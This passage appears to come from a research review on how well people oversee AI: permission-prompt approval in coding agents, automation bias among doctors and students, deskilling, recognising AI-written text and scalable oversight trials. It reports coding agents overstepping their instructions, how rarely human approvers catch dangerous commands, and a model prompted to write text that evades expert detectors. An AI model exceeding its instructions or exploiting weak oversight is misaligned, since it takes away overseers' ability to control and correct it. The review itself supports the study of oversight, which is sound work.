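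Other studies of developers support parts of both explanations. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people move between setting limits in advance, watching the agent work and reviewing the result, depending on the risk, the task's importance and the time available. That sounds like a change of method, but they also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so designers should not treat it as a stable preference.

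In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and so did those who knew of security or privacy incidents. Knowing about the risks evidently did not make people careful, although heavy users may hear about more incidents. Developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than it was asked to. People can notice these problems with the direction of the work without reading every command.

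Some users write rules in advance about what an agent may do instead of deciding each time, but this can reduce protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review in a study where 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Salerno and colleagues report that the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative.

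### Do people read permission prompts?

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request. The approval rate is 93% according to Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Almost half of active users of the command-line version have set up standing permissions for shell commands, and nearly all of these permissions are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

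Such a high approval rate alone can't show that many people click without reading, though the August article takes it as a sign that they do. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they clearly use their judgment on some questions. This may be because a plan is easier to have an opinion about than a shell command.

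Anthropic also reports a much better test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

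The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The drop during sessions may be partly due to a change in who was being tested, because people who approve without reading get through 50 requests sooner. The article does not say whether the command appeared at a random point. But even the figure for early in a session is very low.

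Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In the March article, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic also wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. The August comparison doesn't contradict this, because it was with an average user. Neither article shows how well the most careful or most experienced users do.

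### What would show whether experienced users have stopped looking

The August test measured error-catch rates by how long a session had lasted, whereas the February data show approval and interruption by how long people had used the product. Tiredness after 50 requests in one sitting is different from what someone learns over 750 sessions. An experienced user might start each day alert and know which commands deserve attention, or might have stopped reading commands months ago.

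To find out, someone would have to plant errors in the work of new and experienced users, let them all use their usual settings, and compare how many errors each group stops. No published study appears to have done this. The experiment with silent defects comes closest, but it was small and tested code review rather than approval of actions.

Anthropic's vendor may have recorded how much each of the 1,053 testers had used coding agents before. If so, it could split them into two equal groups by experience and have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 percentage points, such as 11% versus 17%. This would show whether experienced people read permission requests better, but not whether they step in well when they have approved everything in advance.

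A test of stepping in would need to plant both wrong turns that the user can still undo, such as an agent starting to rewrite the wrong part of a program, and actions that do their damage at once, such as deleting a database. If experienced users have stopped looking, they should miss more of both than new users do. If they have changed how they supervise, they should catch at least as many wrong turns as new users do, but they may still fail to prevent the deletion because they would notice it too late.

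Such a test should also compare automatic approval with how people actually handle requests, rather than with ideal review. Someone who would have refused only 14% of dangerous commands when asked loses little protection by no longer being asked. They would be safer watching the agent if that let them stop even 20% of dangerous actions before they did harm.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, so a further rise in automatic approval in usage data will no longer show that users chose it.

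## Doctors and students taught about AI

People who use AI for hundreds of hours seldom find out which of its errors they missed, so experience may teach them little about checking its output. A course can tell them how AI systems fail. Marcoccia and colleagues left open whether such teaching protects people from wrong advice, but several trials with doctors, school students and online volunteers provide relevant evidence.

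### Trained doctors and faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical resources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which version each doctor had been given. They gave points for plausible diagnoses,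 for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points | −19.7 to −8.3 |
| Main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points | −26.6 to −10.0 |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the drop in scores on the three faulty ones. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, doctors who saw planted errors scored about 62% for their main diagnosis on the faulty cases, compared with about 90% for the other group. The drop was presumably larger among the doctors who read the advice.

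Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors still do worse when an AI's advice is wrong, but it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points, or 14, or 5. Finding out would require giving the same faulty advice to doctors who had not taken the course.

It is also unclear how much of the loss came from believing false advice, because doctors who saw an error also lacked the correct advice that the other group had. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan in which 58 AI-trained doctors diagnosed similar written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If correct advice helped as much in the later trial, losing it in half the cases would lower a doctor's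 score by about 14 points, the whole observed loss, even if the doctor never believed a false suggestion. The match could be a coincidence, since the cases may have differed in difficulty, but the later trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot rule out that the missing advice explains the loss.

An experiment with nurses did include an unaided comparison. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes how 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about ten past intensive-care patients, with and without AI predictions. Compared with having no AI, their ratings separated emergencies from non-emergencies 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A loss of 100% means that the ratings no longer separated the two kinds of patient, and a larger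 loss means that non-emergencies were rated as more concerning than emergencies. Misleading advice can therefore be much worse than no advice, which makes it likely that at least some of Qazi's doctors were misled too.

The abstract of the Qazi trial gives no results by experience or earlier use of AI. The researchers also did not register confidence as an outcome (*Trust or Verify?*, AEA RCT Registry, 2025), so the trial measures how far errors got past doctors but not whether doctors felt sure about them.

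Other studies of clinicians have conflicting results about who resists bad advice. The nursing researchers write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. But *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". This is the reverse of what the technologically confident Greek teachers seemed to show, though the finding concerns deference to AI advice in general, not only to bad advice.

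### A workshop on questioning AI

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of teaching students about AI. At a French middle school, 76 students aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not.

The workshop covered how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Students then discussed common problems in AI output and practised in small groups. They read a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, sent it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question. The practice problems and the later test were on different subjects.

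Two days later, each student solved six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt. Nobody told the students that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
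| Final score (of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop had its largest effect on follow-up questions, which the students had practised. The workshop group's judgments of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been good enough, as they should. It is less clear whether the students became better at recognising poor prompts. They accepted somewhat fewer prompts, both good and poor, and the measure of how well they told the two apart (a *d*′ of 0.53 compared with 0.28) did not differ significantly between the groups. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made students act on doubts they would have had anyway.

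If that is right, teaching people to act on their doubts might help a reviewer who notices something odd but lets it pass. It would not help the programmers who produced evidence of a silent defect without recognising it.

The evidence has weaknesses. The school's timetable decided which classes attended, so one class may simply have been better at science. The analysis accounts for each student doing several problems but not for whole classes being assigned together, which probably makes the p-values too small. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. The students were also improving their own use of a chatbot rather than looking for factual errors in finished work, a task that Clerc and colleagues left outside the workshop's scope.

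Two questionnaires that the students filled in before the test did not predict how they behaved. One covered their attitudes to generative AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, and the other covered how they monitor their own thinking. Their correlations with the final score were 0.01 and 0.04. With 116 students, the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.19, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. The workshop also barely changed what students said about AI, so a school that evaluated it by questionnaire alone would have concluded that it did almost nothing.

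### Reading about AI's limits

Puppart and Aru tested a much shorter lesson. They randomly gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The longer text took about four minutes to read. The students then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT that they could accept or reject. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

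Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, which is not a significant difference. But they rejected significantly more of the correct ones (37%, compared with 19%). The two groups were almost equally confident in their answers (3.58 and 3.67 out of 5).

The data don't rule out that the text made students less willing to accept ChatGPT's advice in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because a general aversion should have reduced acceptance of wrong answers too. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7 points, but with so few students, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. A text that made students reject perhaps 15 more of every 100 recommendations, right or wrong, would fit both results. The students would then have become more cautious but no better at telling good advice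 from bad.

Puppart and Aru removed five students who had read the longer version of the text in under 30 seconds. This left the more conscientious readers in that group, and they still got no detectable protection, which makes the evidence against the text slightly stronger. Other short texts have worked, however. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which five minutes of reading made people less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice.

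### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026) tested the shortest intervention, a single sentence, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. They asked people to imagine they were clinicians and classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled 60 samples and was always wrong about one kind, in which the cells were split 60 to 40. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

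In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives participants' error rates on the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

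| | With the AI's advice | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

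Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their first experiment only weakly supports this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from people who had no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment and almost none in the third while the AI was giving advice. Because the wording was the same both times, the results can be combined. Weighted by precision, they suggest that the warning prevented about 9 errors per 100 such samples while the AI was on (interval 1 to 16) and about 12 afterwards (interval 5 to 18). That is a useful reduction for a one-sentence warning, but people who had never seen the AI's advice made an error on only 4% of these samples. In the third experiment,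 even those who had read the warning were wrong about eight times as often.

Most people knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, over 80% of both AI-assisted groups said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the people given no information made the most accurate estimate but followed the wrong advice most often. Participants gave these answers at the end, so they may have been less sure earlier. Even so, an overseer can know roughly how often a model fails and still not notice when it does. Showing people a model's error rate may correct an inflated opinion of the model without helping them much with individual cases.

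The German research centre TRR 318 reports that telling people to be sceptical of AI advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. In the experiment, Peters and Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and let the advice get worse over time.

### Facts, caution or practice?

None of these experiments taught only facts about AI. Puppart and Aru's text came closest. Students who read it believed afterwards that they knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they did not become detectably better at spotting its mistakes. Knowing that a language model predicts the next word helps people understand why it can be wrong, but it doesn't help them find the error in a particular proof.

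General caution seems to help when people can easily check the answer. Anyone who looked carefully at Vicente and Matute's tissue samples could see which colour was more common, so a cautious person lost nothing by looking again. The warnings did not make people reject correct advice. The Estonian students' puzzles were hard to solve, and someone who distrusts a recommendation but can't work out the answer will reject good advice along with bad. Much oversight of AI is closer to the puzzles, because the answers are hard to check.

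Practice at checking looks most promising, because the French workshop changed what students did on unfamiliar material two days later. But the workshop combined practice with facts and caution, and it lasted two hours, so the extra time could explain the result. A better test would teach two groups the same facts for the same time and let only one practise. The doctors in Qazi's study had 20 hours of teaching that included critical evaluation, which may or may not have involved finding errors in medical advice.

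Telling people which outputs to doubt may work better than any of these. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial with AI-trained doctors. All 72 saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. A random half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

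The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, though the experiments with warnings suggest that an overall figure does little alone. The combination may also work less well on real errors. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so other models had a fair chance of noticing something wrong. When a model makes a mistake of its own, other models may make the same mistake and show a green light. Puppart and Aru mention that Chiang and Yin also reduced over-reliance by telling people when to be careful, using a short text that said the model performed worse on unfamiliar data.

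People might defer less to AI if they formed their own judgment before seeing its suggestion, even if they were taught nothing about AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. They deferred particularly strongly when they saw an explanation first. A course could have people practise committing to an answer before they look at the AI's.

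### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Regular work with AI may weaken the skill people need to check it, whatever a course has taught them. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of quality is a doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma.

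In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced, covering 1,443 patients. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

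Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, notes that after AI arrived, the centres chose at random which colonoscopies would use it. The doctors therefore did not simply keep the easy cases for themselves. The patients' age and sex do not explain the drop either, although both strongly affect detection. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. HMP Global Learning Network reports that, after adjustment for such differences, the odds of detection after AI exposure were 0.69 times the odds before. The unadjusted rates give 0.73, so the adjustment made the drop slightly larger.

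The study compared two periods and had no centres that went without AI throughout. Other changes at those four centres over the winter, such as in workload, staffing or which patients came, could therefore have lowered the rate. The months before AI may also have been unusually good. Because each doctor examined many patients, a bad quarter for a few doctors could move the average more than you would expect from the number of patients.

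Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have looked less carefully because they had got used to a system that would alert them. Budzyń and colleagues describe the result as a possible negative effect on behaviour, and in a published reply Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research on automation bias. If the doctors had only stopped looking carefully, a reminder could perhaps correct that, whereas they would need practice to regain a lost skill.

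A comment quoted in the press release on Scimex called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the findings of a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, as "a reassuring signal". So it is not settled whether regular use of these systems makes doctors worse, and the answer may depend on how a centre uses them.

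Some signs of the same problem appear outside medicine. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes an MIT study in which 67 people judged over four weeks whether news headlines and images were real. AI assistants made them 21% more likely to judge correctly, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had dropped by 15.3%. Waning effort could explain part of that drop. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made its mistake on 24% of the relevant samples after it was removed, compared with 6% among people who had never used it. The whole task took about 13 minutes, so they must have picked up a bad habit from the AI rather than lost an old skill.

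### Could lost skill make people overconfident?

If skill falls and people's opinion of their skill stays where it was, they become overconfident without ever having thought more highly of themselves. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let $s_t$ be the percentage of errors that a reviewer can catch unaided in month $t$, and $\hat s_t$ the percentage they think they can catch. Suppose that skill falls by $d$ points a month and that the reviewer corrects a fraction $k$ of their misjudgment each month:

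$$s_{t+1} = s_t - d, \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat s_t + k\,(s_t - \hat s_t).$$

The overestimate $g_t = \hat s_t - s_t$ then follows

$$g_{t+1} = (1-k)\,g_t + d,$$

and levels off at $d/k$. A reviewer who loses one point a month and corrects half the misjudgment each month ends up 2 points too confident. One who corrects only a tenth of it ends up 10 points too confident. Without any correction, the overestimate grows by a point every month for as long as skill keeps falling. Slow feedback can therefore do as much damage as fast loss of skill.

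People who always work with AI are likely to be slow to learn how well they perform without it, because they see only the joint result, which may be excellent. Doctors who perform colonoscopies get better feedback than people in most jobs because they can look up their detection rates. But a doctor who did 100 unaided colonoscopies before starting to use AI and another 100 unaided afterward would have trouble noticing a 6-point drop in detection rate, since chance alone produces differences of about that size. The doctor would need to do roughly 400 in each period for the drop to be statistically significant.

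This mechanism could make heavy users overconfident even if using AI had no direct effect on how they see themselves. It would not apply to people who have only taken a course or who merely rate their AI literacy highly. It could also have the opposite effect, because people who worry about getting rusty may lower their self-ratings by more than their skills have declined.

Nobody appears to have measured the lag. Budzyń and colleagues measured what doctors found but didn't record what they expected to find. METR's developers misjudged how much AI sped them up, which is a different question from whether they could still work well without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that the AI-only group underestimated their final test scores, but this was a single experiment rather than months of regular use. A direct test would compare people's estimates of their unaided performance with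 their actual unaided performance, before and after they start using AI, and do the same for colleagues who don't use it. Colonoscopy centres could easily collect half of this by asking doctors to guess their detection rate each quarter before showing it to them.

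## Frequent chatbot users who recognise AI-written text

Regular work with AI may weaken some skills, but it may also teach people to recognise AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found five freelancers who, without training, could tell AI-written articles from human ones with few mistakes. This is the strongest known case in which heavy use goes with better judgment.

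Russell and colleagues took 150 articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, a language model wrote a counterpart of similar length from the same title and subtitle. Annotators read 60 articles per round, half of them by AI, in random order and without titles. They judged whether a person or AI wrote each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their reasons in a paragraph.

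Five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork did the first round. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing, and they performed at about chance level, labelling 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and labelled 58 of the 60 articles correctly. The researchers then recruited ten more people who often used language models, had edited their output and had a background in writing or editing. Five of the ten passed a trial with five hard articles, and four of those who passed then labelled at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly. These four and the editor from the first round became the study's "experts" and did four more rounds.

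| Source of the AI articles | Experts' average accuracy | Least accurate expert | Majority vote | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first round) | 95% | 90% | 60 of 60 | 4.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 75% | 60 of 60 | 4.38 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 88% | 60 of 60 | 4.48 |
| o1-Pro | 88% | 58% | 59 of 60 | 4.21 |
| o1-Pro, "humanised" | 83% | 48% | 60 of 60 | not given |

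The experts did just as well when GPT-4o had paraphrased the AI articles sentence by sentence. For the last round, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they used, turned the lists into a guide, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool a reader who had the guide. The experts' majority vote was still right about every article. Over all five rounds, it was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. Pangram's was the only automatic detector in the study that did about as well.

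One of the five experts did badly, though this doesn't show in the majority vote. They caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased articles, but only 5 of the 30 by o1-Pro and none of the humanised ones. They took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both. In the first round, they had explained a correct verdict with the words "I know all the tells now". Accuracy in the later rounds ranged from 76% to 97% across the five experts, so an organisation that hired only one of them could have got very different results depending on which one it chose.

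### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24%, and factual accuracy in only 7%. The study therefore shows that they recognised a style, but not whether they would have noticed a false claim in an article.

The four nonexperts noticed some of the same features as the experts but misread them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The nonexperts also expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, but human writers make more.

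Some clues were easier to find because every AI article in a round came from the same model and much the same prompt. Nearly two-thirds of the GPT-4o articles included someone called Emily or Sarah, and one expert remarked on how many qualifications Dr. Emily Carter had accumulated. Someone who reads a single article can't spot such repetition. But the nonexperts saw the same 60 articles, and the repetition didn't help them.

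### Were the experts better calibrated?

In the first round, the experts were only slightly more confident than the nonexperts (4.39 versus 4.03 out of 5), although they were right 95% of the time and the nonexperts about 52%. If a rating of 1 means 50% confidence and 5 means certainty, with equal steps in between, the experts' average rating corresponds to 92% confidence and the nonexperts' to 88%. The experts would then be about 2 points underconfident and the nonexperts about 35 points overconfident.

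This doesn't mean that the experts knew themselves better. Both groups gave high ratings, and high ratings suit people who are nearly always right.

A better test is whether the experts knew when they were likely to be wrong. Their confidence fell when they began judging o1-Pro articles, and in the humanised round they gave the lowest confidence rating 15% of the time. However, four of the five were as accurate on the plain o1-Pro articles as on the paraphrased ones, so at least some of the doubt may have been unnecessary. The averages don't show whether the expert who was failing became less confident. The paper does not report an AUROC, but Russell and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so anyone could calculate it.

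### Did using AI teach them the skill?

The experts' accuracy in the first round partly reflects how they were selected, because the researchers kept only people who scored at least 90%. But the same five people judged new articles in the later rounds and were right 90% of the time on average, so their skill was real.

It is much less clear how common the skill is among frequent users. Four of the ten recruits succeeded, though the main text of the paper mentions only those four, and the total of ten is in the appendix. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 17% to 69%. Five of the six who failed had judged only five articles, so some of them may have been good at it too. Counting the original editor, 5 of 11 frequent users who worked with text reached the standard, compared with none of the 4 other people. If frequent use made no difference, all five successes would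 still fall among the 11 about 15% of the time.

The experts also worked as editors, proofreaders, writers or teachers. Skill with language isn't enough by itself, since three of the four nonexperts had jobs that involved writing or editing. Heavy chatbot use doesn't seem to be enough either, because the fourth used chatbots every day in a finance job. Perhaps people need both, or perhaps people who are already good at noticing style are more likely to get work editing AI text.

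Practice during the study can't explain the result, because the experts did well in their first round and nobody told them which articles they had got wrong. They could have inferred from being invited back that they were doing well, and this may have raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

### Larger studies find no benefit from use

A much larger experiment found no sign that frequent users were better at recognising AI-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages. Each pair had one passage by a person and one by GPT-4o, and participants were asked which was human. A random half of the participants learned the right answer after each pair.

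People without this feedback chose correctly 55% of the time, and people with it 65%. How often participants used AI had no detectable effect in either group. When the two groups' estimates are combined, daily AI users could have had up to about 2.3 times the odds of a right answer that people who never used AI had, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The passages were only about 100 words long, and the question about AI use did not distinguish people who edited AI text from people who asked AI for recipes.

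The two groups were almost equally confident on average, but without feedback, people were less likely to be right the surer they were. Their odds of a right answer were less than half as high at the highest confidence rating as at the lowest, and at the highest rating they were wrong more often than right. With feedback, the odds were about 70% higher at the highest rating than at the lowest. That rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the groups in how confidence related to accuracy was ($z$ of about 3.2). Seventeen answers with feedback were enough to correct much of the false confidence.

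This is partly because participants usually found the AI passage easier to read and wrongly assumed that the more readable passage was the human one. Feedback weakened this assumption.

Many other people overestimate their ability to spot AI text. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), an experiment on fake product reviews, found that participants were much more confident than accurate and that their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Familiarity with language models brought no clear advantage. The journal version of the Czech study, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025), describes research in which both novice and experienced teachers were overconfident about spotting AI-written student essays.

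Domain expertise doesn't seem to help people much in recognising AI-written text. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes a study in which 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI advice from advice written by experts.

*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that participants as a whole rated AI-written and human-written news almost identically, but those who said they knew more about fake news judged the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). However, familiarity with fake news may have little to do with using AI.

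The conflict also matters outside the laboratory. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviewers who allege that books about AI were written by AI. Many of these reviewers probably know AI well, but the paper does not establish whether they can recognise AI text or only think they can.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the test by Russell and colleagues with frequent users and 2026 models. Some of the experts' clues probably no longer work. According to Novaknown's *How to Tell AI Writing From Human Writing* (2026), the word "delve" had nearly disappeared from chatbot output by the end of 2025, and the em dash is becoming rarer.

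However, the models still have recognisable styles. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), who include all three researchers from the 2025 paper, asked AI models which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The texts therefore contain enough information to identify their source, but people may not be able to detect it.

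AI-written text is harder to recognise when the model drops its default style. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three automatic detectors on text by GPT-5.5 and other models. The Decoder reports that they were almost flawless on plain AI text but missed up to one in five passages that imitated a particular author. People who rely on a model's usual style to spot its text may have the same trouble, as the expert who trusted slang did. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that two raters were fairly good at spotting chatbot answers to a survey, and suggests that this was mostly because respondents weren't trying to hide them.

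Organisations may no longer need human experts just to tell whether AI wrote a text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones.

### Why use might teach style but not error-catching

A possible explanation is that chatbot use gives people feedback about style but very little about errors. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph knows that AI wrote it, so every answer is a labelled example of AI style. The user learns of a subtle mistake in the paragraph only by checking or when something goes wrong later.

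Suppose a person reads 1,000 chatbot answers, 50 of which contain a subtle error, and notices five of the errors. They have seen 1,000 known examples of the chatbot's style but only five known errors, probably the most obvious ones, and have accepted the other 45 faulty answers as correct. They would think the chatbot is wrong 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, and that they catch every mistake. Heavy use could therefore make people overconfident about errors while making them better at recognising style.

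This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. It fits the findings that the freelance experts rarely mentioned facts and that, in a small study of programmers, experience with coding agents had no detectable relationship with catching silent defects. The Czech experiment is the best support, because the researchers assigned feedback at random and it improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy. But Milička and colleagues mention an earlier study in which immediate feedback did not help people detect AI text.

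The same Czech experiment provides the best evidence against the hypothesis. People who used AI every day were not detectably better at recognising its style than people who never used it, as they should have been if labelled examples were enough. Most users may pay no attention to the style. Somebody who wants a recipe reads the answer for its content, whereas an editor who has to make an AI draft sound human must work out what sounds wrong with it. That would explain why people who edit AI text had the skill and the finance worker did not.

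The hypothesis also implies that heavy users should become better at anticipating mistakes that users soon notice, such as code that won't run or a citation whose source can't be found, but not mistakes that stay hidden. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds in the same set of outputs and comparing heavy users with people who are new to AI.

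## Judges and raters in scalable oversight experiments

In everyday use, people seldom learn which of an AI's subtle errors they accepted. Experiments on scalable oversight can measure how often people accept such errors because the researchers know the right answers. They give people questions that most of them couldn't answer alone, show them a model's answer or some other kind of AI help, and count how often they reject wrong answers. These experiments compare kinds of help. None of those below varied participants' familiarity with AI or reports its main results by familiarity, but they do show how much the help changes what an overseer catches.

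### Checking a model that is usually right

In two studies by Recchia and colleagues, people knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on three-quarters of the two-choice questions, which covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

The first study recruited 192 participants online, who answered four questions each. GPT-3.5 had got one of the four wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Participants stated how likely they thought each possible answer was, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then stated new probabilities. A tutorial taught them ways to spot the model's mistakes, such as restarting the conversation and rephrasing the question. Before the chat, a randomly chosen half also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

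Before the chat, people got 55% of the questions right, hardly better than guessing. Afterwards they got 71% right, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. They moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, though less when it was wrong. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong (38%), compared with about 82% of the cases where it was right.

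Even the 38% overstates how well people caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 switched to defending the right answer during the chat. Another 12 had causes such as a lucky guess or a slip in entering the answer. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Looking for contradictions would miss an error that the model repeats every time.

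Reading arguments for both answers seems to have made people more accurate when the model was wrong, and no less accurate when it was right. Those who read them scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for other participants. If the two groups did equally well on the questions the model got right, the overall gap implies a gap of about 16 points on the questions it got wrong. However, the researchers had not planned to compare the groups on those questions separately, and their planned test of overall accuracy found no significant benefit.

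The people who read both arguments also had Brier scores about 14% worse, because they were less confident in the model's answers, most of which were right. An employer who ranked overseers by Brier score alone could therefore prefer those who trust the model most, as long as the model is usually right.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

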